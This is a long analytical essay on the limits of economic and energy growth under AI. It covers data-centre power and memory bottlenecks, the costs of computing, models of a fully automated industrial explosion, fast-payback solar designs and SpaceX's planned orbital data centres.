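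Caplan's reply applies here too, since the number of atoms does not measure value. Hanson and Karnofsky therefore tried to describe what such wealth would mean to someone who had it. Hanson imagines a person living at subsistence level with an ordinary dislike of risk. This person can take either today's average income or a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that brings the future standard of living only if every die shows a one. If that standard were 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence, the person would choose the dice. Hanson thinks no experience could be that good for a creature like us.

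In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky supposes that one blissful second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a year of such seconds, 2% growth would reach that total value in about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150 because he overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold.) He says that this is not proof, and that 2% growth could in theory last that long.

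I find both arguments more convincing as reasons to shift the burden of proof than as proofs. A trend that has lasted a few centuries is weak evidence that it will continue for another ten thousand years.

Neither is much help in predicting the next century or two. Hanson expects growth to slow because improvements in design become harder to find. Growth of 4% a year means a billionfold gain every 529 years, and he doubts that even a million years of design work could produce virtual worlds that people would value as highly as that rate implies.

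### An economy that sells computing

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* compares Hanson's calculation with physical limits on energy and computation, and finds that they support the same conclusion. Those limits matter most for an economy whose main product is computing. Both Caplan and Murphy's economist used virtual worlds to show that value can grow without more resources, but virtual worlds run on computers, and every operation on an ordinary chip takes energy.

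For a given chip, energy and hardware are very hard to substitute for each other, because a second processor is useless without power. At the prices Ho and colleagues give, an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so electricity is 9% of the total. If chips became a hundred times cheaper and nothing else changed, the total would fall only tenfold, from $33,000 to $3,300, and electricity would make up 91% of it. Energy's small share of the cost today therefore does not show that it would stay unimportant if automated factories made chips abundant.

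Designers can loosen this constraint by running more chips at lower speeds or by making each operation use less energy. Suppose that data centres' power use grew from 55 GW to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W, which would add 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs from sunlight, and that chips reached Forethought's limit for ordinary computing. Power would rise about 22,000-fold and efficiency about 3 million-fold, allowing some 65 billion times as much computing as now. That increase would be enough for about 840 years of growth at 3% a year, or about 95 years at 30%.

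Beyond that point, an economy confined to the Earth and to ordinary chips could grow only by getting more value from each operation. Better software can do this, as it already does in AI, but nobody knows how much more value it can add. A civilisation that collected more power in space could keep adding operations, but a millionth of the Sun's output, about 320,000 times the power in this example, would support only another 430 years of growth at 3%.

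## What limits the growth of AI today

AI developers today have to find enough power and chips to open the data centres they have planned. Data-centre construction so far shows which of these they are short of and how much they will pay for more.

### How much electricity data centres use

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, after five years of growth at 12% a year. Their use rose to 485 TWh in 2025. In April 2026 the agency projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, and in November it raised the projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

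| Year | Data centres (TWh) | Average power (GW) | Share of world electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | 47 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 | 55 | 1.7% |
| 2030 (projected) | 1,000 | 114 | 3.0% |

The last two shares use the world electricity consumption totals in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. Consumption is lower than generation because power lines lose some electricity. Data centres account for just under a tenth of the expected increase, so most of the new power stations and lines would be needed even without them.

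AI uses only part of this electricity, but its use is growing fastest. In the IEA's April report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) expect data centres built mainly for AI to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, an average of 17 GW. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people increasingly ask for videos and multi-step agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

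Forecasts of data centre electricity use in 2030 vary widely. Stout, a consultancy, reports that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects American data centres alone to use between 521 and 843 TWh. The upper figure would leave only 157 TWh of the IEA's world total for all other countries combined, probably less than they already use.

The IEA bases its projection of electricity use on the number of servers that the computer industry expects to ship, then allows for shortages. A forecast made this way will tend to show electricity use growing about as fast as the supply of chips, so we can't use it to tell whether power or chips will be the limit.

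### Waiting for power

Musk forecast in January that there would be more chips than power to run them. He has a commercial interest in this forecast, since SpaceX hopes to put data centres in orbit, but many people without such an interest agree that power is the problem. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. The AI developer Anthropic, which would benefit from quicker permits for power plants and lines, has said that American AI will need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028.

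The best evidence for their view is that developers can build data centres faster than they can get the equipment and grid connections to power them. A data centre can be finished in one to two years. Spencer and Singh report that transformers take two to three years to arrive on average, and that gas turbines could take around five. In many places, a grid connection can take as long as five to ten years. Utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably, the grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026), so the shortage is more likely to cause delays than blackouts. Some data centres will wait years for full service, while others will accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain.

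In Texas, the queue of large customers requesting a grid connection grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The highest demand the state's grid has met is 85 GW. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the earlier queue, and if that share still holds, they account for some 170 GW of the current one. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* puts the total capacity of the world's data centres at about 120 GW.

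Most of that queue could not be built soon even if Texas had the power. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory-chip factories can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. At that rate, filling the data centres in the Texas queue would take the world's entire output for six or seven years. Grid operators in many places now demand more money up front and proof that a project is ready, to find out which applicants are serious.

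Turbine orders are better evidence than applications, because buyers must commit money. World orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. American customers ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40% of the total, which puts world orders near 130 GW. Together, the leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. But analysts could trace only about 5 GW of orders directly to data centres. Utilities in states with many or fast-growing data centres ordered part of a further 24 GW. Data centres are therefore competing for turbines in a shortage that they did not mainly cause. Companies now also order early to secure a place, which makes the backlog longer.

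Many developers hope to avoid the grid queue by building gas plants beside their data centres. They have proposed more than 75 GW of on-site power, and the IEA has tracked 50 GW of it by satellite. By February 2026, builders had finished only about 5% of the tracked capacity and had not broken ground on 75%. These plants also need spare turbines, because a gas turbine is available for 85–95% of the year, while data centre operators expect power at least 99.999% of the time. A one-gigawatt data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, and the spares come from the same backlogged factories as the rest.

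### Waiting for chips

The IEA calls electricity a "binding constraint" in some areas and also uses the phrase for memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep them busy. A gigabyte of it takes three times as much silicon wafer to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The leading AI systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes each, and those of 2027 will have more than 1,000.

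Memory makers could not keep up with demand, and the price of memory rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Over roughly the same period, stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to get running, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Factories that package finished chips with their memory were also short of capacity in 2025 and still were in November 2026.

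These shortages are evidence against Musk's forecast. If chips that nobody could power had been piling up around the world, buyers would have had less reason to compete for memory, and the memory shortage should have eased by now. It has not, although some companies may well own chips that they cannot yet power.

Money and public consent are also limited. The largest data-centre companies plan to invest about $715 billion in 2026, nearly all the cash their businesses generate, and they are borrowing more. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* cites a case study of Anthropic that found finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Local opposition has had a more visible effect. In the second quarter of 2025, it helped block or delay 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion.

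Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, in an essay listed on Epoch's *AI energy use* page. Data centres have been built fast enough to make this plausible. By Epoch's count, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The IEA identified 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity grew about tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026. Developers evidently found power for these sites, but the IEA's count excludes any projects abandoned for lack of it.

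Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity but has trouble delivering it to data centres. This would explain why a developer can wait years for a connection in a country with power to spare, during which the data centre can't use that power.

Casey Handmer called chips the key bottleneck to AI's growth when Patel interviewed him in 2025 for *China is killing the US on energy*. Handmer has an interest in large solar projects. He founded Terraform Industries, which is developing a way to make fuel from solar electricity, and he says data-centre companies often call him for advice. He described AI companies as "power availability sensitive" rather than "power cost sensitive". Electricity is only about 10% of the cost of answering a user's questions, he said, so they could pay far more for it and hardly notice.

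Musk would agree with that sentence, but he and Handmer differ over whether money can make power available on Earth. Handmer thinks it can, because a developer who can't get a turbine can build a solar farm. He estimates that a one-megawatt data centre in Texas would need about 10 acres of panels and a day's worth of batteries to run 99.99% of the time. Five gigawatts would need about 50,000 acres, which he considers affordable compared with roughly $250 billion for the processors. He also predicted that by 2027 most data centres breaking ground would run mainly on solar power. In April 2026 gas still dominated developers' plans for on-site generation, so his date looks too early.

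### What a gigawatt of AI computing costs

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power, and the equipment draws 71% of its maximum on average. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh, or $83.40 per MWh. The yearly bill is then

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 TWh

7.1 million MWh × $83.40 = $0.59 billion

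Electricity makes up 7% of the total cost of $8.5 billion a year. Most of the rest is capital cost. Epoch converts each purchase price to a yearly cost by multiplying it by the fraction that the owner must recover each year to repay the money with a return. This fraction is 0.24 for servers, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and 0.13 for buildings.

A separate estimate by Epoch AI puts the purchase price at $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. At the same rates, the hardware would cost $7.2 billion a year and everything else $1.8 billion. The sum is slightly higher than in the first model and would make electricity about 6% of the total.

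Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, gives a higher electricity cost of $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, with hardware losing six times that amount in value, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The brokerage Bernstein reached the same power bill by assuming 15 cents per kWh, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. At that price, a gigawatt running at full power all year would cost $1.3 billion.

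| | Epoch AI | Foxconn |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | $0.59 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Other costs per year | $7.9 billion | $7.8 billion (hardware depreciation only) |
| Electricity's share of the total | 7% | 14% |
| Rise in the total if the power price doubles | 7% | 14% |
| Power price that would double the total | 15 times as high | 8 times as high |

Doubling the price of electricity would make computing about 7–14% more expensive. The 14% figure is probably too high because it comes from Foxconn's numbers, which leave out buildings and financing. Based on Epoch's figures, electricity would have to cost about $1.28 per kWh to double the cost of computing.

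Handmer's solar farms would cost more than grid power, but not prohibitively more. His design needs about 10 GW of panels for each gigawatt of computing, because the sun doesn't always shine and the farm must cope with the worst weeks of winter. At the usual installed price of a dollar per watt, the panels cost $10 billion. Annualized at Epoch's rate for buildings, that is $1.3 billion a year before batteries, about twice the grid bill. Handmer thinks the price could fall a lot, since the bare panels cost 8 cents per watt without tariffs.

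### Telling a delay from a limit

Power can be scarce even if it makes up a small share of costs, since a developer who is short of it may be willing to pay far more than the usual price. Economists call the most that a buyer would pay for one more unit of an input its shadow price. Whichever of power and chips is the binding constraint has a high shadow price, and the other has a low one.

The cost of on-site gas power gives some idea of what developers would pay for electricity. Spencer and Singh calculate that it is $180–220 per MWh in the United States if the turbines are available 85% of the time. Large industrial customers pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power in states such as Texas. At $200 per MWh, the data centre in Epoch's model would pay $1.4 billion a year for electricity, and its total costs would rise by 10%.

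Waiting can cost much more than that. A company that has bought its servers and finished its building but has no power still bears most of the $7.9 billion a year in other costs. On-site gas costs about $0.8 billion a year more than power at the grid price in Epoch's model, so one year of waiting costs as much as paying that extra amount for nine years. The company would be better off buying the gas plant if it could get one. An interruptible connection would be cheaper still. If the utility cut the power for 1% of the year, the company would lose computing worth roughly $85 million.

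A company that hasn't yet bought its servers has less reason to hurry, since it can delay the purchase or build elsewhere. This may help explain why developers have started building only a few of the many gas plants they have announced. The announcements suggest that many developers expect to be short of power, but only the plants under construction show what they will pay for it.

Buyers have paid ten times as much for memory, which is strong evidence that its supply was limiting the production of AI servers in early 2026. At first, the higher prices mostly affected who got the existing supply, because no company could open a new factory in time. Power and memory can also limit growth at the same time in different places. A worldwide shortage of memory affects the total growth of AI. Local grid queues affect where AI grows more than how much it grows, as long as enough sites elsewhere have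 power, because a server that can't be connected in Virginia may be connected in another state.

High prices also encourage suppliers to expand. If production stays flat even after manufacturers have had time to build, however much buyers offer, the shortage reflects a more fundamental limit rather than a delay. Memory makers are now building factories, and turbine makers are expanding too, though Handmer gives a reason why turbine makers might be cautious. A new turbine factory takes three to five years to start paying off and needs about twenty years of orders to recover its cost. Its owners cannot be sure that the AI boom will last that long, or that solar power won't undercut them. A turbine shortage could therefore persist for years simply because manufacturers don't want to take the risk.

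### The next five years

Until about 2028, the memory shortage will probably limit the number of AI servers the world can add more than electricity will. The memory shortage should end first, and power could then become the tighter constraint, because a turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2031 and some grid connections could take longer. On-site gas will help only a little. Spencer and Singh expect 15–27 GW of it worldwide by 2030, enough to run 9–20 GW of data centres after allowing for spare turbines. In the United States, on-site projects would cover 6–13% of the growth in data-centre capacity. Most new data centres will have to get their power from the grid, so faster connections would help AI grow more after 2028 than they would now.

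The terawatt of AI that Musk and Patel discussed is out of reach on this timescale, mostly for reasons other than energy. If factories made 25 GW of AI servers a year and each server lasted five years, the total in use would level off at 125 GW. Keeping a terawatt running would take 200 GW of new servers a year, eight times the maximum that current memory production can support. At Epoch's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, the hardware would cost $6 trillion a year.

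These shortages limit AI at power levels far below what the planet can support. The IEA projects average demand of 114 GW in 2030, about a ten-thousandth of the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W at which waste heat would rival today's warming from carbon dioxide. Developers are waiting for memory factories, transformers, turbines and permission to connect to the grid.

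## How fast energy supply could grow on Earth

The shortages that hold back data centres arise because the world's factories and workers can make only so much equipment a year. Several researchers have asked how fast the energy supply could grow if AI and robots did all the work, including building more robots. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. No current system can do this, and one that can may be years or decades away.

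### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to speed up in three stages, though they call the paper a rough research note. First, AI systems would direct human workers, which might raise output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually very small machines would take over production, because smaller machines are quicker to build.

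Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the robot stage by how long the number of robots takes to double. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. To estimate how fast automated factories could double it, they compare the roughly $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturing produced in 2022 with the $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings it used. If all that value went into new factories, it would match the existing stock in about two years, or in 1.4 years if each new factory began producing at once. Better management by AI could shorten this time by a factor of two to four. A separate estimate, based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost, also gives a doubling time of about a year.

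They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take a year and a half in total, and the three after that nine months. The total time would stay below six years however many doublings followed, so some other limit must stop the process.

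Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest rate at which mach  populations could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest a minimum doubling time of days or weeks for machines. Their cost curves would allow much faster growth. Extended to 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, the most favourable curve has the population doubling in less than a second, which is mainly a reason not to extend such curves over nine powers of ten. That many robots would also need 10¹⁶ W at the 100 W each that Davidson and Hadshar assume, more than solar panels on all the world's land could supply in Murphy's scenario.

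### What the industrial accounts imply

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He bases his estimates on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and on companion tables that record the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

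A single industry that makes everything it needs is enough to show the method. Each dollar of its output has three uses:

1 = a + d + g × b

Here, for each dollar of output, a is the value of the materials and services used up, and d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Producing a dollar of output a year takes equipment and buildings worth b, so growing at a rate g requires adding g × b of them a year. With illustrative values of 0.5 for a, 0.05 for d and 0.75 for b, g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.6 per year. This is a continuous rate, so output doubles in ln 2/0.6 years, or just under 14 months.

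Binder uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to solve the same equation for 398 industries at once and find the mix that can grow fastest together. The next table shows how the result changes as Binder adds more obstacles. Binder assumes that factories run around the clock except for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
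| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consuming nearly half of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Replacing the workers with robots barely slows growth, because a $30,000 robot that does work worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. For the robots' computing, Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, a tenth of Sharma's. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46.

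In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. That shift would take time. A later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

These estimates assume the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy where workers are expensive. Binder also calculates growth for an automated economy that drops its offices, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner and revives some older methods. American industry in 1947 used more labour and less machinery for the same output than in 2017, which is an advantage when robots make labour cheap. His central estimate is that such an economy would grow at a rate of 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months.

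### Energy payback time

An energy system's payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

Payback time limits growth because new energy systems take energy to build. Suppose a system delivers an average power P, and each watt of new capacity takes as much energy to build as it delivers in a time T. Growing at a rate g means adding g × P watts a year, which uses energy at a rate of g × P × T. The system cannot use more than it delivers, so

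g ≤ 1/T

With an energy payback time of one year, the supply cannot grow faster than 1 per year, or double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else limits growth. If only a tenth of the energy goes into expansion, the limit is 0.1 per year and doubling takes at least about seven years.

Other industries have payback times too. For the machine-tool industry, for example, it is the time needed to make enough machine tools to replace its own. Binder calculates these times for the present economy and for one that replaces fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels, again assuming that robots do the work and factories run around the clock.

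| Industry | Payback time with current technology (years) | Payback time if all-electric and solar (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Electricity generation | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy (per year)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

At a growth rate of 1.15 per year, the economy would double every seven months, and at 0.48 it would double every 17 months. Both rates seem to leave out construction delays. Binder includes those delays, but assumes no time is lost to permits, and gets 0.88 per year for what appears to be the same economy with current technology.

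Energy has the longest payback time in both cases, but it limits growth much more in the solar economy. With current technology, oil and gas extraction alone could grow at a rate of 9 per year, about eight times the maximum for the whole economy. The economy grows more slowly because every industry also needs the products of the others. If energy were free, the maximum would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Energy is therefore one of several inputs that together slow growth here, rather than the binding constraint in the strict sense.

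In the solar economy, the payback time of electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 per year, not far above the limit of 0.48 for the whole economy. If energy were free, its source would no longer matter, so the maximum growth rate should again be near 1.5 per year, about three times the solar economy's 0.48. The case that energy will limit a fully automated economy is therefore stronger if that economy runs on today's solar panels than if it burns fuel. But such an economy could not burn fuel for long. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

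### Solar panels that last a year

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, panels installed a year ago supply only a small part of the energy, so there is little reason to make them last. Binder therefore designed a solar power system to last one year and use as little material as possible.

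The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines roll out over the ground and fix with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that half a micrometre is enough. In a sunny place the film delivers an average of 40 W per square metre, and making a square metre takes about 4.1 MJ. The panel therefore takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

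Most of the energy goes into the rest of the system, including batteries that run on iron ore and air to store power for the night, and aluminium lines that carry it to users. With batteries and a 1,000 km line, the energy payback time is 10.4 days, so the supply could double in about a week if the factories already existed.

Building the factories takes energy as well. In a slowly growing economy, an aluminium smelter's own energy cost is spread over decades of production. In an economy growing at a rate g, the average smelter is only 1/g old, so each tonne of aluminium bears more of that cost. Binder's limit becomes

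g × (T₀ + g × K) ≤ 1

where T₀ is the 10.4 days and K, which represents the factories, is 154 days squared. Solving for g gives 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and starting up factories raise this to 16 days.

| Design | Payback time (days) | Doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot, no batteries | 1.7 | 9 |
| Used on the spot, with batteries | 4.3 | 10 |
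| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with batteries | 10.4 | 16 |

A solar panel that generates the energy used to make it in one year, and lasts 25, produces 25 times that energy over its life. Binder's system, with batteries and a long line, has a short life, but in a single year it produces about 35 times the energy used to make it. According to Faster, Please!, the economist Derek Lemoine argues that solar-powered robots could keep making panels and more robots indefinitely, as long as this ratio of energy produced to energy used is high enough.

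Several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody mass-produces panels with two perovskite layers, and the battery's catalyst has worked for only hundreds of hours but would need to last a year. Binder also assumes unlimited robot labour and materials that arrive just when factories need them. He finds that doubling times would still be no more than about a month if every step in the supply chain lost up to twelve days to transport and waiting. With factories that use as much equipment as today's, the design with batteries and a long line would take 32 days to double, before counting any delays.

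Binder used the AI model Claude to help with the design, and to size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. He warns readers not to take the precise numbers too seriously. But even if both T₀ and K were ten times too low, the formula would give a doubling time of only about 81 days.

### Materials and land

Some of the materials in Binder's system are scarce. He compares the amounts the system would need with world reserves, the deposits that miners could profitably extract now. The last column of the table shows reserves divided by the amount needed per watt.

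| Element | Needed for 1 PW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 0.19 or less | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 12.4 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1.1 PW |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3.2 PW |

According to Binder, iodine and caesium would run short at about 100 TW, and tin near 1 petawatt (PW), which is about 50 times present primary energy use. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and other light-absorbing materials might not need caesium.

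Known copper reserves would run out once solar panels covered about a fifth of the land. Binder says copper would become a problem only after panels covered most of the land, but this is true only if miners can also extract the copper in poorer and undiscovered deposits, which he estimates at 5 to 6 billion tonnes in total. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, though motors and transformers would need to be somewhat larger.

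The amounts in the table are also only enough to build the system once. Since the panels last a year, the economy would have to recycle nearly all its iodine and caesium every year or find new supplies. Recycling thin films on that scale would need a separate industry.

Covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6 PW, close to Murphy's estimate. That is about 300 times current primary energy use, so reaching it would take ln(300)/g ≈ 5.7/g years if supply grows continuously at a rate of g per year.

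| Growth | Rate per year | Doubling time | Time from 20 TW to 6 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use, 1965–2024 | 0.024 | 29 years | 240 years |
| Automated, all-electric, today's solar panels | 0.48 | 1.4 years | 12 years |
| Automated, current technology | 1.15 | 7 months | 5 years |
| Binder's short-lived solar system | 16 | 16 days | 4 months |

The twelve-year figure is more relevant than the five-year one, because an economy that grew at 1.15 per year by burning fuel would run into the limits on oil and the climate long before it reached 6 PW. Neither figure includes the years needed to convert today's economy. If the first two doublings took six years, as in Binder's essay, the twelve-year figure would rise to about 15 years and the five-year figure to about 10.

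Solar panels cannot cover all the land, because some is needed for farming and dark panels add heat, but covering one per cent of it would supply about 60 TW. At a growth rate of 0.48 per year, energy supply would reach that level in a little over two years. If robots can multiply this quickly, supply would reach the Earth's limits much sooner than present growth suggests, making Musk's case for building in space more urgent. Otherwise, supply could keep growing on Earth for far longer.

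### From possible to likely

These models calculate how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post introducing an interview with Binder, objects that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." Grilo is right about the growth rates, which assume full automation and heavy reinvestment. Binder separately argues that people would choose to grow this fast because countries and companies that reinvested less would soon fall behind their rivals. A country that doubled its production every year would, after two years, produce four times as much as an initially equal rival that had not grown.

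Economists who have studied full automation generally agree that its effects would be large. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, with machines that can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to growth about ten times as fast as today's, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. They put the odds of such growth this century at about even, but warn against applying economic models far outside the conditions where they have been tested. That warning applies especially to Binder's tables, which describe an economy full of human workers.

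Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do them. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. A twentyfold rise in energy use would bring it to 400 TW. Growth on that scale would require nearly everyone to learn the remaining jobs and agree to do them, so the true limit would probably be lower.

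#### Chips and robots

The doubling times of a few weeks apply only to the energy system and its factories. Binder's design assumes a supply of robots and their chips, and he acknowledges that such complex products need longer supply chains, which could limit growth more than energy does. His calculations for the whole economy include robots and computing, but they treat a robot factory as a blend of existing industries, such as machinery and electronics, because there is no mass production of humanoid robots to measure.

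Readers of Binder's first post argued that advanced chips would be the real bottleneck. He answered that chips are a small share of the equipment that a growing economy needs, and that it could make up for long waits by expanding chip production earlier, though he had not examined the industry in detail. One can estimate the effect of a long wait from a formula in his third post. If an economy would grow at a rate k without delays, and all new equipment takes a time τ to start working, its growth rate is

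g = k × e^(−gτ)

With k = 1.15 and τ = 2 years, about the time needed to get a new memory factory running, g is 0.46 and the economy doubles every 18 months. Long construction times would slow growth without preventing it. The formula covers only time, but a chip factory also depends on specialised machines and skills that few companies have. AGI might acquire those skills quickly, but input-output tables can't show whether it would.

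#### Permits and public consent

Local opposition and grid rules already delay data centres, and an economy that doubled every year would need far more land. Forethought's summary of the interview claims annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation", but the growth rates in Binder's fast scenario do not support this because he removes all regulatory time from it.

He expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because a robot economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its hosts very rich. The amount of land needed partly supports this view. At 40 W per square metre, panels on a tenth of the United States would supply about 36 TW, nearly twice the energy the world now uses. Permission from one large country would therefore be enough for several doublings. Reaching 6 PW would require every country's consent, and their inhabitants would have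 to give up their land.

#### The historical record

World energy use has never grown nearly this fast. In Our World in Data's figures, the fastest doubling took about 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, and energy use rose only about tenfold over the past century. A large power station can take five to ten years to build.

Binder answers that past economies could not manufacture workers. Extra factories were of little use without people to run them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. I think this largely answers the historical objection for a fully automated economy, since none has ever existed. It does not support forecasts of such growth while people still do most of the physical work. For that period, the historical record is the best evidence available.

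Some forecasts of energy growth would fail no matter how fast new supply could be built. Some enthusiasts think it plausible that energy use will rise a thousandfold within 10 or 20 years of AGI, to 2 × 10¹⁶ W. That is more than three times what Binder's panels could supply if they covered all the world's land, and known fossil fuel reserves would last about three months at that rate. Nuclear fusion might provide the energy, but the heat could make the planet uninhabitable.

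## Collecting sunlight beyond Earth

Computers in space would take up no land, and they would radiate their heat away from the Earth. Proposals for putting them there range in scale from data centres in Earth orbit, to factories on the Moon that make satellites, to a swarm of collectors around the Sun made from a planet's material. Only orbital data centres have got as far as licences and test hardware.

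### A million satellites

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve up to a million data-centre satellites. The satellites would fly between 500 and 2,000 km up and communicate mainly by laser, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the network, which SpaceX calls Starmind, on 25 November. It rejected objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, as TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reported. Critics worry about collisions and debris because only about 17,000 satellites operate today.

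SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from deployment deadlines. Instead, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026), the company must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or lose the licence. The FCC has also accepted SpaceX's debris-limitation plan only for satellites below 600 km, and the company must file a final plan before it launches any higher. This condition could apply to nearly the whole constellation, because SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives an example arrangement of 998,240 satellites that would all fly between 686 and 1,002 km.

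In March, SpaceX announced a satellite with 100 kW for its processors (SoftwareSeni, *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing*, 2026). The company's FCC application gives 100 kW per tonne rather than per satellite (Converge Digest, *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh*). In June, Musk showed a larger design with an average of 120–150 kW for computing (Grush and Arroyo, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*, 2026).

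A million satellites at 100 kW each would have 100 GW in total, nearly twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. The application called the network a "first step" towards Type II, but it would be a very small step, since a millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 billion times 100 GW.

### What orbit offers and what it costs

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, is almost never in the Earth's shadow. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The satellite also needs few batteries and no grid connection, so its owner avoids the grid queues that delay data centres on Earth.

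Only half of the satellites in SpaceX's example would get the full benefit. The other half would orbit at about 30 degrees to the equator and pass through the Earth's shadow on every circuit, spending up to about a third of their time there.

#### Radiators

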